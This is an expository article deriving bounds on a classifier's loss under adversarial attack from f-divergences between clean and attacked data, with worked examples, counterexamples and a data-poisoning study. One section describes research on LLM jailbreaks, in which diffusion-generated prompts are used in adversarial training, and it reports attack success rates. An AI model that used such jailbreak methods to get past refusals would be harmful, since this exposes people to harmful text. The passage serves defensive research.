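# Bounding the loss under adversarial attack by the divergence between adversarial and clean data

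## Adversarial examples, loss under attack and f-divergences

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary data but much worse on data altered to mislead them. A change too small for a person to notice can be enough to change the label the network returns. Such an attack turns the distribution of ordinary, or clean, data into a distribution of attacked data. If the two distributions are close in a suitable sense, a classifier with a low loss on clean data cannot have a much higher loss on attacked data. Upper bounds on the loss under attack make this precise by combining the loss on clean data with a divergence, a number that measures how far apart two distributions are.

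Such bounds have to cover a wide gap between performance on clean and attacked data. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, and RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models trained to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard have a mean accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly.

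### Loss with and without an attack

Let P be the clean distribution, from which unperturbed inputs x and their correct labels y come. A loss ℓ(h(x), y) scores the output of a classifier h against the correct label, and the clean loss is its average:

L(h) = E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Training usually uses the cross-entropy loss instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which matters later because some bounds require one.

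The attacker can change x only within a perturbation budget, usually a radius ε in a stated norm. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, the norm is the largest change to any single colour value and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the classifier's loss on it rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the classifier to mislabel the changed input. The two definitions agree under the zero-one loss if the classifier labelled the original input correctly. A norm ball defines exactly what the attacker can do, but it is a crude model of which changes people fail to notice.

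The usual way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent. It starts at the clean input or at a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has left the budget, the method projects the point back to the nearest allowed one, and the cycle repeats. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

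For a given attack a, which replaces x by a(x, y) and leaves the label alone, the adversarial loss is

L_a(h) = E_P[ℓ(h(a(x, y)), y)]

The worst-case adversarial loss puts the strongest possible perturbation in place of a particular attack:

L_max(h) = E_P[max ℓ(h(x′), y)], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x

The maximum is taken inside the average, so this adversary picks the most harmful change for each example separately. No attack within the budget can cause a higher loss, so L_a(h) ≤ L_max(h). *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares this definition with others in the literature. One uses the most harmful deterministic map from inputs to inputs, another the most harmful random map, and a third the most harmful distribution that an adversary can reach for each label without moving any probability further than ε. Each gives a loss at least as high as the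 one before, and the paper derives conditions under which all the definitions give the same loss.

In practice, nobody computes the maximum for a large network; an attack approximates it from below. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that the search comes near the maximum but doesn't prove it, since, as Zhao warns, a failed attack may have missed a better perturbation. The 75.28% above is the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. For the same classifier and budget, the RobustBench leaderboard lists 73.10% under a different attack, which approximates gradients through an unusual component of the model. This raises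 the adversarial loss from 0.247 to 0.269, and the worst-case loss may be higher still.

### The adversarial distribution

So far we have described the attack as changing individual inputs, but the bounds require us to treat it as changing the whole distribution. If we draw a pair (x, y) from P and apply the attack, we get the pair (a(x, y), y). The distribution of these attacked pairs is the adversarial distribution, P_adv. In measure theory, P_adv is called the push-forward of P under the attack map. The probability that P_adv gives to a set of pairs is the probability, under P, of all the pairs that the attack sends into that set.

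The gain is that the loss under attack becomes an ordinary loss. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, prove this for the strongest attack: the worst-case adversarial loss under P equals the plain expected loss under the image of P. The same change of variables works for any attack, so

L_a(h) = E_{P_adv}[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Applying one classifier to both clean and adversarial data is a case of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) explicitly treats the problem this way, with clean data as the source domain and adversarial data as the target.

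For example, suppose the input is a single number, the labels are A and B, and the classifier answers B whenever the input exceeds 0.5. The clean data put probability ¼ on each of four pairs, and the attacker's budget is ε = 1. The classifier already gets the second pair wrong. The attacker can push the first input from 0 to 1, where the classifier also gets it wrong. The inputs at 2 and 3 are too far from the threshold for any allowed change to affect the classifier's answer, so the attacker leaves them unchanged.

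| Input | Correct label | Classifier's answer | P | P_adv | P_adv / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | B (wrong) | ¼ | ½ | 2 |
| 2 | B | B | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| 3 | B | B | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

The clean error rate is ¼. The error rate under attack is ½, which is the probability that P_adv assigns to the only row of the table with a wrong answer.

An attack may also be random. If it pushes the first input to 1 only half the time, P_adv becomes ⅛, ⅜, ¼, ¼, and the error rate is ⅜. *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by treating an attack as a rule that assigns each clean input a probability distribution over the ball of radius ε around it. Projected gradient descent with a random start is one such attack.

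P_adv also depends on the classifier. If the threshold in the example moves from 0.5 to 1.5, the attacker has to perturb the second and third inputs instead of the first. Even when the attack procedure is fixed (say, twenty steps of projected gradient descent), the map it produces changes with every update of the network. A divergence measured for one classifier therefore need not hold for the next. Tu and colleagues avoid this dependence by considering the worst distribution within a certain transport distance of P, chosen so that P_adv lies within it for every classifier. Bounds based on f-divergences use the particular P_adv, so they still depend on h.

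### f-divergences

The last column of the table holds the density ratio, r = P_adv/P, which tells how much more likely a data point is under attack than in clean data. If the attack changes nothing, r is 1 everywhere. An f-divergence measures how far r strays from 1, on average over clean data:

D_f(P_adv‖P) = E_P[f(r)]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and it determines how much each deviation of r from 1 counts. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, trace the family to Ali and Silvey and to Csiszár. An f-divergence is never negative, because f is convex and so the average of f(r) under P is at least f of the average of r, which is f(1) = 0. The next table lists the five members of the family that matter most for what follows, and its last column gives their values for the four points under the deterministic attack.

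| Divergence | f(t) | Range | Symmetric | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | 0 to 1 | yes | 0.250 |
| KL (Kullback–Leibler) | t ln t | 0 to ∞ | no | 0.347 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0 to ∞ | no | 0.500 |
| Squared Hellinger | (1 − √t)² | 0 to 2 | yes | 0.293 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t ln t − (1 + t) ln((1 + t)/2) | 0 to 2 ln 2 | yes | 0.216 |

Total variation, the easiest of these divergences to interpret, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, it determines how well anyone can tell the distributions apart. If a data point is equally likely to come from P or P_adv, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability (1 + total variation)/2, which is 62.5% in the example. The chi-squared divergence squares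 the deviation, so it gives far more weight to a few very large ratios than to many small ones. The random attack, which moves half as much probability, halves the total variation to 0.125 but cuts the chi-squared divergence to a quarter of its value, which is also 0.125.

Definitions of these divergences differ between authors by factors of 2, which carry over into the bounds. Sason and Verdú leave out the ½ in total variation, so theirs runs from 0 to 2, and they use "squared Hellinger distance" to mean half of the quantity in the table. Many machine-learning papers halve the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Different generators can also define the same divergence. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because r − 1 averages to zero under P. For example, (t − 1)² and t² − 1 both give chi-squared.

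The value of a divergence can also depend on the order of its arguments. The convention here is D(P_adv‖P), with the adversarial distribution first and the average taken over clean data. Order makes no difference for the three symmetric divergences, but it can for KL and chi-squared. In the four-point example, both are finite in the order of the table and infinite in the reverse order, because the attack leaves no mass at 0, where the clean data have a quarter of theirs. In the order of the table, KL and chi-squared become infinite when the attack creates inputs that clean data never contain. This problem is serious enough to need its own section.

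### Processing the data cannot increase a divergence

Suppose someone applies the same function g to clean and attacked data, for instance by cropping every image or by keeping only a network's internal features. The data-processing inequality states that the two resulting distributions are no further apart than the originals, for every f-divergence:

D_f(g(P_adv)‖g(P)) ≤ D_f(P_adv‖P)

This holds because, where g merges several data points into one, the new density ratio is an average of the old ones, and a convex f of an average is at most the average of f. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) puts this in terms of detection by noting that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to distinguish. The result also holds when g is random.

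An especially useful choice of g maps each pair (x, y) to a bit that is 1 if the classifier gets the pair wrong and 0 otherwise. The probability that the bit is 1 is the clean error rate on clean data and the adversarial error rate on attacked data. In the example, these probabilities are ¼ and ½. The chi-squared divergence between the two bit distributions is ⅓, below the 0.5 for the full data, and their total variation is 0.25, the same as before. The divergence between the bit distributions grows with the gap between the error rates, and it is at most the divergence between the full distributions. If the divergence between clean and attacked data is small, the attack therefore can't raise the error rate by much.

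### The shape of the bounds

Most of the bounds take one of two forms. In the additive form, the divergence contributes a penalty on top of the clean loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest case is

L_a(h) ≤ L(h) + TV(P_adv, P)

where TV is the total variation between the distributions of labelled pairs. On the four points the right-hand side is ¼ + ¼, exactly the error rate under attack. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) has a bound of this form for domain adaptation. It compares inputs without their labels and so needs a further term for disagreement between the two labelling functions. It also omits the ½ in total variation, which doubles the penalty.

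The inequality also gives a lower bound on the total variation between clean and attacked pairs, equal to the drop in accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy falls from 93.60% to 73.10%, the total variation must be at least about 0.2 if the test accuracies are close to the true ones, and any method that returns a smaller value is then wrong.

In the multiplicative form, the divergence inflates the clean loss. Tran and colleagues bound the average square root of the loss under attack by

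√L(h) × (1 + √χ²(P_adv‖P))

For the four points, this bound is 0.5 × 1.71, or about 0.85. The true value is 0.5, so the bound is much looser here than the additive one. Its advantage is that the penalty shrinks with the clean loss, whereas an additive penalty stays the same however accurate the classifier becomes.

Both forms speak of expected losses, which nobody can observe. A generalisation bound closes that gap: it is an upper limit on an expected loss in terms of quantities measured on a finite sample, plus an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. For a single classifier chosen in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n clean examples,

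L(h) ≤ (average loss on the sample) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 held-out images and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. If training used the same images, the error term must be larger, because a flexible enough model can fit them by chance.

When the data of interest come from a different distribution than the sample, the bound includes a further penalty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier results in which this penalty is a KL divergence, a total variation or a transport distance, and derives a family of penalties that includes other f-divergences. For an adversarial attack, the additive version of the bound is: adversarial loss ≤ average loss on clean examples + divergence penalty + error term. The clean loss is easy to measure, and the error term follows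 from a formula. The divergence is hard to estimate because it compares two distributions that are known only through samples, and the adversarial distribution changes whenever the classifier does.

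## Comparing inputs alone, inputs with labels, or features

The loss depends on both an input and its correct label, so the bounds above compare distributions of labelled pairs. Many published bounds compare the inputs alone. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) bounds the adversarial loss by the clean loss plus twice the total variation between clean and attacked inputs. Tran and colleagues also leave labels out of the divergences in their chi-squared bound. By the data-processing inequality, dropping the labels can only shrink the divergence and so tighten the bound, but without a further assumption the resulting bound can be false.

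### The swap example

Suppose the clean data consist of two inputs, a with label 0 and b with label 1, each with probability ½. Each lies within the perturbation budget of the other. The attack replaces a with b and b with a, but does not change the labels.

| Pair | P | P_adv |
|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) | ½ | 0 |
| (b, 1) | ½ | 0 |
| (b, 0) | 0 | ½ |
| (a, 1) | 0 | ½ |

Both inputs still have probability ½ after the attack, so the density ratio between the clean and adversarial input distributions is 1 everywhere, and every f-divergence is 0. But a classifier that predicts 0 on a and 1 on b is always right on clean data and always wrong under attack. An additive bound that compares inputs adds a clean loss of 0 to a divergence of 0, which gives 0 when the adversarial loss is 1. A multiplicative bound also gives 0. The clean and adversarial distributions of input-label pairs have no pair in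 common, so their divergence is as large as possible: total variation is 1, squared Hellinger is 2, and KL and chi-squared are infinite. With total variation between pairs, the additive bound gives 1, which equals the adversarial loss.

The four-point example above contains the same swap. With the threshold at 1.5, the classifier makes no errors on clean data. The strongest attack with ε = 1 moves the input at 1 (label A) to 2 and the input at 2 (label B) to 1. All four inputs keep probability ¼, so the clean and adversarial input distributions match. But the error rate rises from 0 to ½, and the total variation between the distributions of input-label pairs is also ½. With the threshold at 0.5, the attack moved one A input onto another A input, so comparing inputs gave the same answer as comparing pairs.

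### The shared-labelling assumption

The density ratio for pairs splits into two factors:

P_adv(x, y)/P(x, y) = [P_adv(x)/P(x)] × [P_adv(y | x)/P(y | x)]

A divergence between inputs uses only the first factor. If the second is 1 everywhere, the two density ratios coincide and so do all the f-divergences. The shared-labelling assumption guarantees this by requiring that one function gives the correct label of both clean and perturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues derive it from two premises, which must hold for every perturbation δ within the budget:

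1. f_adv(x + δ) = f_adv(x), so a perturbation never changes the true label.
2. f_adv(x + δ) = f(x), so the label of the perturbed input is the one that the clean labelling function f gives to the original.

They conclude that f_adv = f. The second premise alone is enough for this, since it includes the case δ = 0. Both premises are plausible only for the images x that clean data contain. If the first held for every possible image, all images would have the same label, because one can fade a cat into a dog in steps smaller than the budget.

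*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* lets the attack change only the input, as above, and separately assumes that the labelling function is the same for both distributions. This assumption doesn't follow from keeping the labels unchanged, because the swap attack also keeps every label, but no single function fits both its clean and its attacked pairs.

Zhang and colleagues call their premises "more like inherent truths" because, they argue, attacks should produce only valid examples. But the paper they cite for this, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 within the usual budget produce some invalid images. Its human study had only three participants, so any estimate of how many images are invalid is rough.

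### Classes closer than twice the budget

If every perturbation of a clean input keeps its label, the balls of radius ε around inputs of different classes can't overlap, so the classes must lie more than 2ε apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checks this on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a restricted version of ImageNet (photographs). It measures the smallest distance between images with different labels, in the same norm as the CIFAR-10 budget above but with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1.

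| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets meet the separation condition after a few bad images are removed. Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a suitable labelling function to exist. The function gives each input the class with the nearest member. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, an input perturbed by ε stays within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so its label does not change.

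This is good evidence for the assumption on these datasets, but it has limits. Under this norm, two images are far apart if a single colour value differs a lot, so separation is easy. The measurements cover finite samples, so the distribution may contain closer pairs; Yang and colleagues argue only that such pairs are too rare to turn up in the test sets. The nearest-class rule also needs the whole of each class, because in a sample, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, an image can lie closer to an image of another class than to any other of its own. The theorem guarantees a consistent labelling of perturbed images, but people might label them differently, so invalid images can exist even in a dataset with well-separated classes.

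If the classes are between ε and 2ε apart, an attacker can push inputs from both classes to the same point in the middle, and no function can label that point correctly for both. The input-only bound still holds. The shared point cannot be a clean input, because it would then lie within ε of a clean input from the other class. It is therefore outside the support of P, where a divergence counts the attacked probability in full with or without labels. If the classes are closer than ε, the attacker can move an input onto a clean input of the other class, as in the swap, and the bound can fail.

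### Noisy labels

The images that Yang and colleagues excluded violate the assumption at any budget, because no function can give two labels to one input. SVHN has an image that appears twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs.

The input-only bound holds if each input has the same probability of each label in both distributions, but an attacker who knows the label can break this condition without changing what any image shows. Suppose u and v are equally likely images of class 0, each within the attack budget of the other, and annotators have mislabelled 10% of each as class 1. A classifier that answers 0 on u and 1 on v has a clean error rate of 0.5. The attacker moves every example labelled 0 to v and every example labelled 1 to u, so the classifier is always wrong. The probabilities of u and v are now 0.1 and 0.9, and the total variation between clean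 and attacked inputs is 0.4. Adding this to the clean error gives an input-only bound of 0.9, which is below the true loss of 1. The total variation between clean and attacked input-label pairs is 0.5, which gives the correct value of 1.

Perturbations can also make the image itself more ambiguous. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, study this effect. They take p to be the true probability of label y given the image x, and let the attack take one step of size ε in the direction that lowers p. The total variation between the true label distributions before and after is then at least

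(ε/2)(1 − p)(σ_m/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M

Here L limits how fast p can change near x, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of p within the budget. The attacked image keeps its old label, so the shift in the true distribution becomes label noise. If an image's label is certain, p is 1 and the lower bound is negative, which makes it uninformative. The lower bound also depends on the strong condition that p curves upward in every direction around x.

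Their experiments support the idea indirectly. Ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarial examples, made from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, clearly overfitted. Training on the unperturbed images or on images with random noise of size 80/255 did not. Label noise would produce this pattern, although overfitting can have other causes.

Small violations of the assumption need not ruin a bound. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, add a term for them. For two classes and the zero-one loss, their result implies

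L_a(h) ≤ L(h) + TV(input distributions) + M

where M is the average difference between the clean and adversarial labelling functions, taken over clean or attacked inputs, whichever is smaller. (They use a divergence that is never larger than total variation.) In the swap example M is 1, and the bound is exact again. If clean labels are reliable and 2% of attacked images no longer fit the labels they inherited, M is at most 0.02. Invalid images therefore cost little as long as they're rare, but finding out how rare they are requires people to label attacked images.

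### Matching features

A network turns an input x into features z = g(x) in its inner layers, and its last layer classifies z. The data-processing inequality makes a bound on features attractive too, and Tran and colleagues state a second version of their bound in terms of features. Training can also change g to bring the clean and adversarial feature distributions closer together.

The trouble is that the shared-labelling assumption can hold for inputs and fail for features. Take a clean input at 0 with label A and another at 10 with label B, each with probability ½, and a budget of 1. The classes are far more than 2ε apart, and "A below 5, B above" labels every clean and attacked input correctly. A network that is sensitive to small changes could still compute these features:

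| Label | Clean input | Clean feature | Attacked input | Attacked feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 10 | +1 | 9 | −1 |

The feature distributions are identical, so their divergence is 0. A last layer that answers A on −1 and B on +1 is perfect on clean data and always wrong under attack. No other last layer has a lower total error, because any answer on a given feature value is wrong for either the clean or the attacked data, so the two error rates always sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues gave the original counterexample of this kind, in which inputs are spread over two intervals that the feature map sends to the same interval with the labels reversed.

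*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) explains why this happens. The probability of a label given features z is the average of its probability given each input with those features, weighted by how likely each input is. An attack changes the weights, and the average is guaranteed to stay the same for any two distributions only if g is invertible. A classifier's g usually isn't invertible, because it discards most of the input.

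Without labels from the second (target) distribution, nobody can tell a good match from a bad one. Johansson and colleagues show this with points in a square, where the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower. The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target data fill the other two. Keeping only the vertical coordinate matches the distributions and lets a classifier label both perfectly. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate matches them equally well, but a classifier that is perfect on the source is then wrong on every target point.

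Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, turn such cases into a lower bound. Let M now be the average difference between the labelling functions on features. Wherever the two functions disagree, the classifier must disagree with at least one of them. Switching from one feature distribution to the other changes an average error by at most their total variation, so

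L_a(h) ≥ M − L(h) − TV(feature distributions)

Mehra and colleagues subtract twice the total variation, but their proof also works with this smaller term. Together, the lower bound and the matching upper bound show that L_a(h) differs from M by at most L(h) + TV. If training drives both the clean loss and the feature divergence to zero, the adversarial loss equals M, which is not part of the training objective.

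Another lower bound, also by Zhao and colleagues, applies when the class proportions differ between the two distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching features fundamentally flawed in the same case. An attack doesn't change the labels, so the proportions are equal and the bound is zero.

In real networks, perturbing an image can give it features like those of another class. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that perturbs an image, within a set limit, until its hidden features resemble those of a chosen image from another class. The picture they reconstructed from those features looked like the other image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) examined ImageNet images perturbed towards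 a target class, and found that the great majority had features close to those of real images of that class. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that, for standard networks, it is easy to construct pairs of images with nearly identical features and completely different content.

These results concern individual images. For the whole feature distribution to stay the same, as much probability must also enter each class's region as leaves it. Mehra and colleagues caused such an exchange between classes by poisoning the training data. They first trained a feature-matching method on MNIST digits and tested it on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where matching raised accuracy from 87.13% to 92.17%. They then added USPS images to the labelled training data, each labelled as the next digit up and together amounting to 10% of the target data. Accuracy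 fell to 0.97% because the method matched the wrong classes. An exchange is therefore possible, but it is not the usual outcome, since matching improved accuracy when the data was not poisoned.

### Matching each class separately

One approach is to match the features of each class separately. In *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a discriminator with a class-aware component. The discriminator is a second network that tries to distinguish clean features from adversarial ones. *Push Stricter to Decide Better* (2021) trains the discriminator to predict the features' class as well as whether they are clean or adversarial. It then trains the classifier so that the discriminator labels adversarial features of class k as clean features of class k.

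This amounts to comparing features with labels. Because an attack preserves the share π_c of each class c, the divergence between labelled features is a weighted sum:

D_f = Σ_c π_c D_f(P_adv(z | c)‖P(z | c))

The loss depends only on z and y, so the additive bound holds for this divergence without any assumption about labelling. This bound is also at least as tight as the one on labelled inputs, by the data-processing inequality. In the example with inputs 0 and 10, the total variation within each class is 1, and the bound correctly gives a loss of 1.

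Domain adaptation usually can't include labels in the comparison, because the target data have none. Some methods use the classifier's own predictions as labels instead, and Mehra and colleagues found that one of these had 90.22% accuracy on USPS with 4% mislabelled data but only 1.92% with 10%. In adversarial training the labels are known, because every adversarial example comes from a labelled training image. But each class's divergence has to be estimated from that class's examples alone, which for CIFAR-10 are a tenth of the data.

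The other reply is to match features without labels but also train on labelled adversarial examples, as *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* and DDAD do. An exchange of classes would then cause a high loss on the attacked training data. But that loss already directly estimates the adversarial loss under the training attack, so the protection against an exchange no longer comes from the divergence. In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, adding feature matching to three existing forms of adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 20-step attack by 0.83 to 2.5 percentage points.

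## Turning an f-divergence into a bound on the loss

The simplest of these bounds start from one identity. Write ℓ for the loss of a fixed classifier on a labelled pair, L for its clean loss, L_a for its adversarial loss and r for the density ratio between attacked and clean pairs. Weighting clean pairs by r turns an average over clean data into an average over attacked data, so

L_a − L = E_P[ℓ × (r − 1)]

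Since r − 1 averages to zero under P, subtracting a constant c from the loss changes nothing:

L_a − L = E_P[(ℓ − c)(r − 1)]

We still need to choose c and separate the loss from the ratio. Under the shared-labelling assumption, r can be the ratio between inputs alone.

### Total variation

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M. (M no longer stands for the disagreement between labelling functions.) Take c = M/2. Then ℓ − c is never larger than M/2 in size, and

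L_a − L ≤ (M/2) × E_P∣r − 1∣ = M × TV(P_adv, P)

With M = 1 this is the additive bound for the zero-one loss. Choosing c = 0 would give 2M × TV, which is twice as large. The bound by Zhang and colleagues has the same factor of 2. The M × TV bound holds with equality when the attack moves probability only from pairs with loss 0 to pairs with loss M, as in the four-point example. If the attack creates pairs that never occur in clean data, r is undefined there, but the same argument works with the two densities in place of their ratio.

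The bound requires a cap on the loss. Suppose an attack moves probability δ from pairs with loss 0 to a pair with loss 1/δ². The total variation is δ, but the average loss rises by 1/δ, so the increase grows as the divergence shrinks. This can happen with cross-entropy because it has no upper limit, and the usual remedy is to clip it. With a cap of 10, a total variation of 0.01 can add at most 0.1 to the average loss. The bound then covers only the clipped loss, which stays at 10 whenever the model gives the correct label a probability below about 1 in 22,000.

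### Real and generated prompts for language models

The total-variation step works for any bounded quantity, including a loss that already includes an attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) applies it to such a loss to study jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to write harmful text it would normally refuse to. Adversarial training perturbs known harmful prompts to make them more effective and teaches the model to refuse anyway. But it covers only the prompts in its dataset, and the trained model may still comply when someone rephrases a request in the past tense. Hu and colleagues therefore generate additional prompts with a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful response and fill in a prompt likely to lead to it.

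Let ℓ_rob(x, y) be the highest loss that an allowed perturbation of prompt x can cause when y is the harmful response. R_pop is the average of ℓ_rob over real prompts, and R_diff is its average over generated prompts for the same responses. The theorem assumes that ℓ_rob lies between −M and M, and that the total variation between real and generated prompts for a given response is at most ε on average. The loss has a range of 2M, so for each response, replacing real prompts with generated ones changes the average loss by at most 2M times the total variation. Averaging over responses gives

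∣R_pop − R_diff∣ ≤ 2Mε

The divergence here is between real and generated prompts, not between clean and adversarial data. The attack is part of ℓ_rob on both sides, so the bound limits the error from training on generated prompts instead of real ones, but not the damage an attack can do.

Hu and colleagues assume a value for ε rather than measuring it. In training, they generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and keep the 16 that work best against the model, so the training prompts no longer follow the distribution in the theorem's bound.

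They tested the method on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks, and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Best earlier adversarial training | Training on generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 75% | 18% |

Nearly all of the improvement is against one attack, which, like the training, uses a diffusion model to write its prompts. On Llama3-8B, this attack breaks 32% of behaviours with the new method and 77% with MixAT, the best earlier method. Each of the other four attacks breaks at most 8% with the new method and at most 4% with MixAT. The results are therefore good evidence of protection against diffusion-generated prompts, but weak evidence of broader protection.

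In another experiment, raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues take this as support for the theorem. But more prompts only improve the estimate of R_diff and leave ε unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test the bound.

### Chi-squared divergence

For the chi-squared bound, take c = L and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

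L_a − L = E_P[(ℓ − L)(r − 1)] ≤ √E_P[(ℓ − L)²] × √E_P[(r − 1)²]

The first root is the standard deviation of the clean loss, and the second is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With V for the variance of the clean loss, this gives the centred form:

L_a ≤ L + √(V × χ²(P_adv‖P))

The loss must have finite variance on clean data, but it needs no upper bound. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) identifies the inequality as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound from statistics. Liu and colleagues state it with the two distributions swapped, so for an adversarial attack their version would require the variance of the loss on attacked data, which is harder to know in advance.

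Under the zero-one loss, V = L(1 − L), so the penalty shrinks as the clean error rate falls. In the four-point example the bound is 0.56, and the true adversarial loss is 0.5.

If the divergence is not too large, this is the best bound that L, V and χ² alone can give. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when r − 1 is proportional to ℓ − L, and a distribution with this ratio exists if r is never negative. For the zero-one loss, this means χ² ≤ (1 − L)/L. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the general condition for distributions that reweight a finite sample. In the four-point example the limit is 3 and the divergence is 0.5, so some distribution with the same divergence reaches the bound of 0.56. That distribution would take probability equally from all three correctly classified pairs, whereas the actual attack takes it all from one.

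The choice c = 0 gives the uncentred form:

L_a ≤ L + √(E_P[ℓ²] × χ²(P_adv‖P))

The uncentred form is cruder, because E_P[ℓ²] = V + L². The difference is small for a classifier that makes few errors, but it can be large for other losses. For example, if the loss is 1 on every pair, no attack can change it. The centred form correctly gives 1, while the uncentred form gives 1 + √χ².

Tran and colleagues use the uncentred form with √ℓ in place of ℓ. The mean square of √ℓ is L, and its mean on clean data is at most √L, so

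E_{P_adv}[√ℓ] ≤ √L + √(L × χ²(P_adv‖P))

This is the multiplicative bound given earlier. Taking the square root of the loss first means the clean loss needs only a finite mean. But a bound on the average of √ℓ does not bound the average of ℓ, because a few very large losses raise the average of √ℓ much less than the average of ℓ.

### KL divergence

The KL bound begins with a different inequality. For any function u of labelled pairs,

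E_{P_adv}[u] ≤ KL(P_adv‖P) + ln E_P[e^u]

The proof takes one line:

ln E_P[e^u] ≥ ln E_{P_adv}[e^u/r] ≥ E_{P_adv}[u − ln r] = E_{P_adv}[u] − KL(P_adv‖P)

The first step rewrites the clean average as an average over attacked data, which leaves out any pairs that the attack never produces. The second step holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. The two sides of the inequality are equal when u = ln r, so KL is the largest value that E_{P_adv}[u] − ln E_P[e^u] can take, which is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

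To bring in the loss, set u = t(ℓ − L) for some t > 0 and divide by t:

L_a − L ≤ KL/t + (1/t) × ln E_P[e^{t(ℓ − L)}]

The last term depends on how often clean data produce very large losses. A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ln E_P[e^{t(ℓ − L)}] ≤ σ²t²/2 for every t, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then at most KL/t + σ²t/2. This is smallest at t = √(2KL)/σ, which gives

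L_a ≤ L + σ√(2KL(P_adv‖P))

Hoeffding's lemma implies that every loss between 0 and M is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2, so the penalty is M√(KL/2). If the loss is 1 on the event where the two distributions differ most and 0 elsewhere, this bound becomes Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). For a bounded loss, the KL bound is therefore the total-variation bound with TV replaced by Pinsker's upper limit, √(KL/2). In the four-point example, the KL bound is 0.67.

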